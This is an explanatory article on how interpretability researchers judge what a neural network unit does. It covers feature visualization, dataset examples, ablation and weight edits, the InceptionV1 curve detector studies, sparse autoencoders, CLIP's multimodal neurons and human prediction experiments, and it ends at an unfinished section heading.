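# Judging What a Neuron Does from Feature Visualization, Dataset Examples and Causal Edits

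## Neurons and three ways to study them

An artificial neural network consists of many small computing elements, called neurons or units, which pass numbers to one another layer by layer. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network does its task well, but nobody assigns a job to any particular unit. So interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, have to find out afterwards what a given unit does.

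Researchers have three main ways to study what a neuron does. They can synthesize an input that makes it respond as strongly as possible (feature visualization), collect the natural inputs it responds to (dataset examples), or deliberately change something and observe the effect (a causal edit). The general approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, take this history as the starting point for the methods used on artificial networks.

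Researchers disagree about how much such pictures prove. In *Zoom In*, the first essay in the Circuits series, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that feature visualization and dataset examples together already make a strong case about what a unit does. In their view, the visualization establishes a causal link, while the dataset examples show how the unit behaves in practice and whether a second kind of input also activates it.

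### What a unit computes

A unit takes the outputs of units in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In InceptionV1, the image classifier on which researchers did most of the early work, that function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

a = ReLU(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

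The result, a, is the unit's activation, and a unit "fires" when its activation is above zero. For example, a hypothetical unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3 fires on inputs of 4 and 1, because 8 − 1 − 3 = 4. Inputs of 4 and 6 give 8 − 6 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the unit doesn't fire. A positive weight excites the unit, a negative weight inhibits it, and the bias sets how much excitation the unit needs to fire.

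An image network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture. This produces a grid of activations called a channel. A 5×5 filter has 25 weights for each channel in the previous layer. When researchers speak of "a neuron" in InceptionV1, they usually mean a whole channel. For example, "4e:55" is channel 55 in the layer named mixed4e. Language models similarly apply the same feed-forward units separately at each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

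Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the usual reason for studying single units rather than weighted combinations of them, which can also be measured. Functions like the ReLU act on each unit separately, which makes individual units special in a way that arbitrary combinations are not. This is a reason to expect some units to be meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one is.

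### Feature visualization

Write a(x) for the activation that an input x produces. Feature visualization searches for

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

that is, for the input with the highest activation after subtracting a penalty R(x) for looking unlike a natural image. The researcher first has to choose what a stands for. It can be one unit at one position, a whole channel, an entire layer, or the score for an output class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article whose recipe later work took up, used whole channels for most of their pictures.

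The search starts from an image of random noise. The computer runs the image through the network, then works backwards to find the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the activation fastest. It moves all the pixels a small step that way and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. The search uses the same calculus as training, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. It ends after a set number of steps or once the activation reaches a chosen level. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps.

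Without the penalty, this mostly fails, because the activation climbs but the picture fills with fine-grained static. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, which a standard classifier labels "bell pepper" but in which a person can't recognize anything. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not claim to fully understand why this happens, but they traced an important part of it to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, because these layers leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also thought the static was closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The experiments in *Probing the Probes* (2025) ran into the same high-frequency artifacts, and the remedy was still the 2017 method.

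So R is necessary, and in practice it covers a family of constraints, some of which are not literally a subtracted term. Each leaves its mark on the picture:

- Smoothing penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step. It removes static, but it also discourages real edges.
- Random transformation shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The 2017 recipe used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5 per cent.
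- A learned prior confines the search to what an image generator can draw. The search then runs over the generator's input code h, maximizing a(G(h)) − R(h), where G(h) is the image the generator draws from that code. The results look the most like photographs, but it becomes hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator.

The same authors also changed the coordinates of the search, adjusting spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of raw pixels. This improved the pictures a good deal, but they could not tell for sure whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different pictures.

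They placed all these choices on one scale, from no constraint to the strongest possible one. With no constraint, the picture contains only what drives the unit, but it may resemble no input the network ever receives. The strongest constraint allows only real photographs, which amounts to searching the dataset. The picture then also includes everything that happens to accompany what drives the unit. Every published visualization falls somewhere in between, at a point someone chose.

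That choice affects what one can conclude. Nguyen and colleagues point to pictures for "bell pepper" that contain scattered pieces of pepper and no whole one. The pictures alone don't show whether the network learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or whether adding more pieces is easier for pixel-by-pixel optimization than assembling one whole pepper. The researchers also note that an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" unit is likely to drive the "impala" unit strongly too, sometimes even harder, so it need not show what is distinctive about the "hartebeest" unit.

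More recent work has kept adjusting the constraint. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed penalties can introduce outside biases. *VITAL* (2025) reports that newer methods still produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant features on modern architectures. It proposes matching the distribution of activations that real reference images produce, instead of maximizing activation. This seems to give more readable pictures, but it also changes the question from what excites the unit most to what realistic input for the unit looks like.

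A single run yields a single picture, and Nguyen and colleagues report that runs from different random starts often converge on similar ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimized several images at once and added a diversity term. For each image they computed a table G recording how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds at the same places, a rough summary of the image's style:

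Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i × activation of channel j), summed over all positions

The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of different images. The search maximizes this term along with the activation, so it favors images that all excite the unit but differ in style.

Unit 143 of layer mixed4a shows how the diversity term can help. The plain visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon similar enough to dog fur in texture and colour to activate the unit. Because the term pushes the images to differ, it can also add unrelated details, such as stray eyes.

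### Dataset examples

Researchers collect dataset examples without optimization. They run a large set of images through the network, record the unit's activation on each and sort the images by activation. They commonly look at the top nine.

Dataset examples are real inputs, so they have none of the artifacts of a search. Nguyen and colleagues list several drawbacks. If a photograph of a bird on a branch makes the unit fire, the bird and the branch are both possible causes. The top nine images may all show one kind of trigger when the unit has several. The image needed to distinguish two explanations may not be in the dataset.

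Sampling from the whole range of activations helps with the second of these. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) divided the range between zero and the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random images from each. If a unit fires strongly for one thing and moderately for another, the images will then include both. Most positions in most images produce small activations, so this method heavily overrepresents the rare strong responses. The images therefore show what the unit responds to at each activation level, but not its typical behavior.

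However the researcher samples, dataset examples remain observations. Whatever regularly accompanies the true trigger in the dataset will show up in them as well.

### Input edits, activation edits and weight edits

Causal edits differ in where the researcher makes the change and where they measure its effect. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) separates studies that change the input and measure the neuron's response from studies that intervene on the neuron and measure the output.

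An input edit tests what makes the unit fire. One can paint out the bird and leave the branch, rotate the image, or build a synthetic stimulus, an artificial input that varies one property at a time. Olah and colleagues used drawn curves to test the units they took to be curve detectors, and suggested rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles to test a unit that responds to dog heads. Feature visualization is also a form of input editing, since it makes a long series of small edits and keeps each one because it raised the activation. It therefore establishes a causal link from the picture to the unit, but not from the unit to anything later in the network.

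To learn what a unit's firing does, a researcher has to change its activation and let the rest of the network run. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average, and steering raises or lowers it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses a more exact edit, replacing the activation with one recorded on a different input. Suppose a unit in a language model is thought to represent years, and the model correctly completes "The year after Y is" for any year Y. The researcher runs the model on one year, records the unit's activation, and then substitutes that activation while running the model on a different year. If the unit carries the year, the answer should change to the correct one for the first year. If the answer stays the same, the unit may still fire reliably on years, but the model isn't using it for this task. Huang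 and colleagues describe this as the difference between a concept the network encodes and one it uses.

Weight edits change the connections between units, and what they test depends on which connections are changed. Setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as ablating it to zero, because the next layer receives nothing from it either way. Cutting one outgoing connection tests only what the unit contributes to one later unit. Changing the incoming weights alters what makes the unit fire, so it tests an account of how the unit computes its response. Olah and colleagues argued that weight edits make claims about small groups of connected units falsifiable, since anyone who understands such a group should be able to predict what an edit will change.

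The sentence "this neuron detects X" tends to blur these two sides. It sounds like a statement about the unit's function, but the evidence for it often concerns only what activates the unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a language model. One feature (here, a unit or a combination of units) was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it shifted the model's output towards war. So the feature seems to promote the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who had read only the sentences that activate it would have called it a business feature and been surprised by the effect of amplifying it.

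Researchers' definitions of a feature have changed to include its causal effects. In 2020, Olah and colleagues defined a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to a property of the input that people can put into words. This definition covers only what activates the feature. The stricter 2026 definition from Barez and colleagues requires the activation both to predict the presence of the concept and to be causally relevant to it, so that raising or suppressing the activation changes the related behaviour.

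### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is 4e:55 in InceptionV1. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added the diversity term to its visualization and got cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argued that it isn't detecting a subtle resemblance between cats and cars, since the visualizations show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. The two descriptions don't quite match, even though the groups of authors overlap, which gives some idea of how much judgement goes into reading the pictures.

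A unit is polysemantic when it responds to unrelated concepts, and people decide what counts as unrelated. A unit that responds to dog heads from every angle doesn't qualify, even though the images vary widely, because they all show dog heads. Barez and colleagues also add a causal condition, that intervening on the unit's activations must affect behaviour tied to each concept. By that standard, pictures alone can suggest that a unit is polysemantic but can't confirm it.

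Polysemantic units make a network much harder to trace. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight covers 25 possible pairs of meanings, and nobody can consider each pair separately.

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. The extra features can fit because an n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Olah and colleagues found an apparent case in InceptionV1, where layer mixed4c has a fairly clean car detector but the next layer spreads the car signal over units that mostly respond to dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) deliberately produced the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few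 features are present in any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a second condition, tolerance for some interference, since features that share units will occasionally disturb each other. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for every feature.

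If features are spread over many units, a natural response is to look for the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of directions dᵢ from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients fᵢ, so that only a few are active at once. Gorton applied this to the early layers of InceptionV1. One unit there responded to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the approach to later layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. According to Barez and colleagues, between 10 and 50 per cent of the dictionary may almost never activate in a badly tuned autoencoder.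 Other features are duplicates, or fail to fire because a more specific feature has absorbed them. Researchers still have to work out what each new feature means, which raises the same problem of evidence as interpreting a unit. Gorton used dataset examples and feature visualization to do this.

The table sets the methods against four claims that a researcher might make about a unit.

| Method | What triggers it | How general the trigger is | Whether it has other triggers | What the network uses it for |
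|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Yes, for the strongest response | Hardly | Sometimes, with a diversity term | No |
| Top dataset examples | Suggestive, since correlated content can mislead | Hardly | Only equally strong ones | No |
| Examples from the whole range | Suggestive, for the same reason | Yes, within the dataset | Yes, if the dataset contains them | No |
| Input edits and synthetic stimuli | Yes | Yes, for the properties varied | Only those the researcher tries | No |
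| Activation edits | No | No | No | Yes, on the inputs tested |
| Edits to outgoing weights | No | No | No | Yes, down to single connections |

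## The curve detector studies and the case for combining methods

The Circuits researchers thought that visualizations and dataset examples alone made a strong case, but they also studied a few units with many methods and checked whether the results agreed. They argued that if all the methods agree about a unit, researchers are unlikely to have missed anything big.

Their main test was a family of ten units in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 that appeared to detect curves. Olah and colleagues picked curves because they fall between the edge detectors that most researchers accepted in early layers and the units for ears, cars or faces that many doubted. The doubters suspected that those units responded to texture or to patterns people can't perceive. Curve detectors are also an easier case than most units, because a computer can draw any number of curves with known orientation and radius, and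 the units are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

The ten units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit in its own orientation. They respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. They also respond more when short lines meet the curve at right angles, an effect the researchers called combing. Combing is clear in the visualizations, and the researchers offered several explanations without favouring one. For example, it might reflect real objects with lines perpendicular to a curve, such as wheels with spokes or clocks with marks around the rim, or it might be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors.

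### Seven arguments and four claims

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these units really detect curves. They thought researchers could use the same seven on other units.

1. Feature visualization: optimizing an image for one of the units reliably produces a curve.
2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect or slightly rotated curves.
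3. Synthetic examples: the units respond as expected to drawn curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. They don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning: when researchers rotate a photograph that activates one unit, that unit gradually stops firing and the unit for the next orientation starts.
5. Implementation: researchers can read a method for detecting curves from the incoming weights.
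6. Use: the later units that rely on curve detectors respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuit: when researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the method, they get units that behave much like the originals.

From these arguments they concluded that curves make the units fire, that each unit has its own orientation, and that any other trigger must be rare or weak, though they explicitly did not rule out a rare one. They also believed the evidence met the standards of neuroscience, the source of the second, third and fourth arguments. The seven arguments partly overlap, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate tests.

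Later in 2020 the same team published a long study of the curve detectors' behavior. They split the statement "these units detect curves" into four claims, because people who disagree about the statement may have different claims in mind.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves activate the units, as opposed to something that usually accompanies curves | Feature visualization, and tracing a unit's response to its inputs (attribution) |
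| Generality | The units respond to many kinds of curve, with little regard to radius, colour, brightness or texture | Drawn curves |
| Purity | The units have no meaningful second function | Hand-labelled photographs from the whole activation range, attribution, and the incoming weights |
| Family | Together the units cover all orientations | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

Visualization also provides evidence about the neuron's purity, because the search produced only curves even with a diversity term. This is good evidence against a second trigger as strong as the first, but little evidence about a weaker one.

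All four claims are about what activates the units. Only the sixth argument covers how the network uses their output, and it relies on reading the outgoing connections. Ablation would add a measurement that none of the seven arguments requires, namely how the network's classifications change when the curve detectors are switched off.

### Unit 3b:379 on photographs

Some experiments needed a lot of manual work, so the researchers ran them on one unit, 3b:379 (channel 379 of mixed3b). They expected the main results to hold for the rest of the family.

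The unit fires on 11 per cent of image patches the size of its field of view. The input to its ReLU averages about −200, so the unit is usually well below the point of firing. When it does fire, the frequency of activations falls exponentially as their strength increases.

The researchers then drew random images from every part of this range, including the negative sums that the ReLU turns into zero. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization, and weak activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Sums near zero mostly came from straight lines or images with no arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. So a curve facing the wrong way suppresses the unit more than having no curve at all.

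However, many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly were photographs of clocks, and someone looking only at these might reasonably call it a clock detector. To find out which part of each image was responsible, the researchers used attribution, which divides a unit's response among its inputs. This is simple for a single layer, because each earlier unit adds its weight times its activation, wᵢhᵢ, to the sum going into the ReLU. The researchers then synthesized an image that excites the earlier units in proportion to the size of their contributions. They ignored the signs so that the image would include what inhibited the unit as well as what excited it. The synthesized images showed that the unit was responding to the curves in the photographs rather than to clocks as such.

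Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and opposing curve (a curve more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation). The images came in equal numbers from successive bands of activation, each 100 wide. When the researchers compared the labels with the activations, different labels clearly dominated at different activation levels.

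Many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves of either kind still activated the unit. Attribution showed faint curves in many of these. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. The researchers concluded that in these cases the unit was better than a person at spotting curves.

The photograph may contain a curve, but attribution alone can't show that it does. The attribution pictures consist of whatever excites the units one layer earlier, and many of those units are themselves early curve detectors. If one of them responded by mistake to something else, the attribution picture would still show a curve. The method therefore shows only that the signal came through curve-related units.

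### Why the researchers weighted by activation

The researchers had oversampled strong activations, the cases they understood best. After they corrected for this, those cases made up a tiny share of the data, because 3b:379 doesn't fire most of the time, and when it does, it usually fires weakly. Most of the images labelled as curves then appeared to be ones where the unit fired weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, since even a low error rate in the huge group of weak cases can produce more errors than there are strong activations. They therefore didn't report what share of all curves the unit detects.

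They measured each activation level's contribution to the unit's expected (average) activation instead:

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

Here p(a) is how often activation a occurs, so each level is weighted by both its frequency and its size. For example, a hypothetical unit might be silent at 890 of 1,000 positions, have an activation of 10 at 100 positions and have an activation of 200 at the other 10. The strongest responses would occur at only 1 per cent of the positions but account for 2,000 of the total activation of 3,000, or two thirds.

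This measure is preferable because later layers receive the activation multiplied by a weight, so a large activation usually affects them more than a small one. It is only an approximation. Some layers, for example, pass on just the highest value in a neighbourhood, so the measure understates how much strong activations matter.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves contribute 55 per cent of the expected activation of 3b:379. The researchers considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. But the rest is about 45 per cent, which is a lot to attribute to errors and noise. Faint curves that the labeller missed probably account for some of it. The 55 per cent figure also depends on one person's labels for one unit, and that person helped develop the hypothesis, although he couldn't see the activations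 while labelling.

### Drawn curves and tuning curves

Photographs rarely contain clear curves, and they don't come with labels for orientation or radius. The researchers therefore wrote a program to draw curves, varied the orientation and curvature step by step, and recorded the activation each time.

The most effective simple drawings activated units up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset, and these drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the visualization. A drawn curve has no clock face or wheel around it, so the drawings are much better evidence for causality than the photographs are. They also supported generality, because changing the colour or filling in the shape had little effect on the activation.

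The responses form a triangle when plotted against orientation and curvature, with tighter curves activating a unit over a wider range of orientations. This is because a tight curve turns through many directions within the unit's field of view, and a full circle contains all of them, while a straight line has only one.

The researchers also checked whether the units respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. They drew angles, which activated a unit most when the two sides together came closest to its preferred curve. When they rounded the corner in stages, the strongest response rose at each stage. So the units favour curves, although they respond partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations.

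The same plots are smooth overall but have fine streaks, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers called the units fragile and expected that changing individual pixels would expose worse failures. "Responds to curves" therefore accurately describes the general trend but doesn't reliably predict the response to a particular image.

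To test the family claim, the researchers rotated photographs and recorded all ten units at once. Each unit's response followed a bell curve around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped firing, another started. A plot of activation against a stimulus property is called a tuning curve. Wrapping it around a circle gives a radial tuning curve, where distance from the centre shows how strongly the unit responds at each angle.

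Radial tuning curves make it easy to compare layers. Curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b also respond, more weakly, to curves facing the opposite way. The researchers called these weaker responses echoes, and the units in mixed3b have none. The plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where none of the ten units responds much. The researchers attributed these gaps partly to double curve detectors, other units in the layer that each respond to curves in two orientations.

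### When one method corrects another

With the clocks, attribution corrected an impression that dataset examples had given. For unit 4a:406, in the next layer, dataset examples corrected an impression from the tuning curve, on which the unit looked like a detector for upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers decided that the unit was better described as a detector for circles tilted in three dimensions, which also explained the extra responses. They admitted that this was partly a judgement call, because 4a is where the network moves from abstract shapes to physical objects.

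In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) gave an example where feature visualization decided between interpretations of a neuron. Unit 4b:409 fires for photographs of dog heads. It could be a dog head detector, a snout detector with a large field of view, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads, and the photographs fit all three equally well. The visualization contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged together, which favours the dog head detector.

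These cases are the best argument for combining methods because each method left open a specific alternative that another could test. A second method adds much less when it would give the same result under both explanations. For example, more photographs of dog heads would not have shown whether the neuron responds to the whole head or just the snout.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The fifth argument depends on the weights, which in InceptionV1 are surprisingly easy to read. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5×5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve surrounded by small negative or near-zero weights, so the later unit fires when early detectors respond to short pieces of curve at the right places along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it at those same places. The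 whole pattern of weights rotates with the later unit's preferred orientation.

This repetition saves a lot of work, since anyone who understands one member of the family largely understands the others. But the grids simplify the network. InceptionV1 computes each of these connections in two steps with a ReLU in between, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together as if the ReLU weren't there. They also found many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

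If the account of the weights is right, it should be possible to build curve detectors from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, did this. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a philosophical analysis of such work, sets out the steps:

- The researchers visualized the weights leading into each unit and sorted the units of the first five convolutional layers into families.
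- They drew a diagram of how the families connect. Filters for small oriented edges feed rough line detectors, which feed line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the final curve detectors.
- They set the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce these families and connections.
- They showed the same drawn curves to both networks and compared the responses.

The hand-built network has about 50,000 parameters. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers. The network's curve units approximated those in the trained network over a range of radii and orientations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of links between neuroscience and AI safety, likewise describes the hand-tuned circuit as reproducing the main findings from the trained network.

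Rabiza takes the match as a sign that the researchers had correctly identified how this part of InceptionV1 is organized. The result directly supports a narrower claim, that the method they described is enough to produce this behavior on drawn curves. Two different circuits can give similar outputs, so the case that InceptionV1 uses the same method also needs the evidence from its weights. The copy is also less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture, and such robustness is part of the generality claim. Some of the connections that the researchers left out may well account for the difference.

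Even so, the test could easily have failed. A researcher can find an explanation that fits a set of pictures, but a wrong account of the weights would probably not have produced working curve detectors.

### How far the result extends

The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it. They reported that they had understood the basics at first glance, from visualizations and dataset examples. They argued from this that a quick look usually reveals the main function of a family of units, and that closer study mostly adds detail.

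The curve detectors support that argument, because a quick reading held up under months of checking. But they are one family, chosen partly because it was easy to check. Olah and colleagues thought the same seven arguments would work for a less obvious family, the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other and seem to help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. They acknowledged that some of the tests become much more laborious for units in later layers.

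In 2020, Olah said the team believed it understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units quite well, with coverage of about 80 per cent in the early layers. The curve detectors are in these early layers, where the approach worked best. The interpretations also came from specialists who had spent thousands of hours with these units. Separate experiments test whether other people can predict a unit's behavior from its images.

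### Curve features that no single unit represents

Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the group of mixed3b channels that contains most of the curve detectors. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known units, while others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps of the radial tuning curve. Gorton tested both kinds with the drawn curves from the 2020 study, so the comparison is fairly direct. It suggests that the network represents the missing orientations but spreads them over several units.

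Gorton also examined one of the double curve detectors. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits the suspicion, and also means what counts as a feature depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

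The 2020 researchers could not categorize unit 44 of conv2d1, an earlier layer. The autoencoder divided this unit into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. Gorton called the work a very early report and presented examples without a systematic count, but the examples are enough to show a limit of the seven arguments. Because those arguments all start from a unit that someone has already picked out, they can establish that the unit detects curves but can't be used to find a curve feature that belongs to no single unit.

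In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, went further and questioned whether the network has separate curve features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction, so it has to split a continuous property such as orientation into separate features. Their method gives each feature a block of several directions. The size of the activation within the block shows whether the concept is present, and its position shows which version.

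A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. On this view, the neurons and the autoencoder features are partial readings of one continuous loop, and the number of curve detectors depends on how one slices it. The researchers rotated a drawn curve through every angle θ and split the block's output m(θ) into waves:

m(θ) = c + Σ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The first wave (k = 1) repeats every 360 degrees, so it distinguishes a curve from the same curve facing the other way. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it doesn't, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. The three account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. Enough waves can describe any repeating signal, so Fel and colleagues compared the result with a random baseline and found it far from random.

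The finding that curves activate 3b:379 still holds, but under the new account it describes how one unit reflects a shared code for orientation, rather than a separate detector. This account also depends on assumptions, because the method looks for low-dimensional blocks and Fel and colleagues present the model behind it as a hypothesis.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues used feature visualization and dataset examples to study much more abstract units in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of the word "spider". Another responded to "thank you" and its equivalents in French, German and Spanish. The researchers called such units multimodal because they respond to the same idea in different forms.

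Purity is harder to judge for the Spider-Man unit than for curve detectors. The unit also responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics, which could be a second function or part of a broader concept. A drawing program also can't vary "relatedness to Spider-Man" in even steps.

The responses to written words led to a prediction that the researchers tested by editing the input. They taped a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. This confirmed that written words strongly affect the model's output, but it didn't show how much any one unit contributed. The effect is also considerably weaker when the captions CLIP chooses from are more descriptive.

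Some of CLIP's abilities had no matching unit. For example, the model can often recognize photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no sign that CLIP combines units for "California" and "city" to do so.

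## Experiments on whether people can predict a neuron from its images

The Circuits researchers interpreted their units themselves, after a lot of practice. But if a set of images shows what a unit does, other people should be able to use the images to predict how the unit will respond to a new picture. Between 2020 and 2023, two groups tested this on more than 2,000 people.

In each experiment, the participant looks at reference images for one unit and then at two new pictures, called query images, and picks the one that activates the unit more. The instructions avoid technical terms and ask, for example, which picture a machine would favor. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so the percentages need some care. Suppose participants know the answer in a share k of the trials and toss a coin in the rest. Their accuracy p is then

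p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1

An accuracy of 75 per cent would mean knowing the answer in half of the trials and guessing in the rest, and 60 per cent would mean knowing it in a fifth. This is a rough guide, because real participants also have hunches, which fall between knowing and guessing.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiments of this kind on units in a network's intermediate layers. The researchers used InceptionV1 and defined a unit's response as the average activation of a channel over all positions. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe or natural photographs from ImageNet. Participants usually saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that produced its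 lowest activations. The researchers included the photographs as a simple baseline and didn't expect them to outperform the synthetic images.

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network. It covered 45 channels, 36 of which the researchers drew at random from across the network. Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs (the margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. By the formula above, they knew the answer in about 64 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 84 per cent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave their correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average.

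A second experiment with 23 participants, 10 of them experts, varied the number of reference images. When participants saw a single synthetic image for each unit, as publications often show, they were right 64 ± 5 per cent of the time, compared with 73 ± 4 per cent for a single photograph. (The paper's abstract rounds the synthetic figure to 65.) With the full set of nine high and nine low images, accuracy rose to 72 ± 4 per cent for synthetic images and 91 ± 3 per cent for photographs, which were again more helpful. The synthetic score was ten points lower than in the first experiment, although participants saw the same number of images, so the exact score seems to depend a lot on which units and people are in the experiment.

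Expertise made no significant difference. It also mattered little whether the researchers chose units at random or hand-picked ones that looked especially interpretable. Separate tests for synthetic and natural images found no significant effect of hand-picking, while a test that pooled them found a small one. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues responded that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but a person can correctly predict a unit's response and still be wrong about its cause. For example, someone who mistook the curve detector 3b:379 for a clock detector would correctly pick a photograph of a clock over one without any curves. A few participants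 also said they used a shortcut based on the reference images with low activations. If one query image clearly resembled those, they could choose the other without knowing what excites the unit.

The synthetic images were also at a disadvantage because they almost always activated the unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, far outside the range that participants had to predict. The researchers tried stopping the optimization once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

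Photographs were not better for every unit. For one channel in mixed4d, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs. For a channel in mixed5b, it was the other way round. Ten answers per unit is very little data, but we would expect this pattern if each kind of image sometimes made up for the other's weaknesses.

### Choosing between two occlusions

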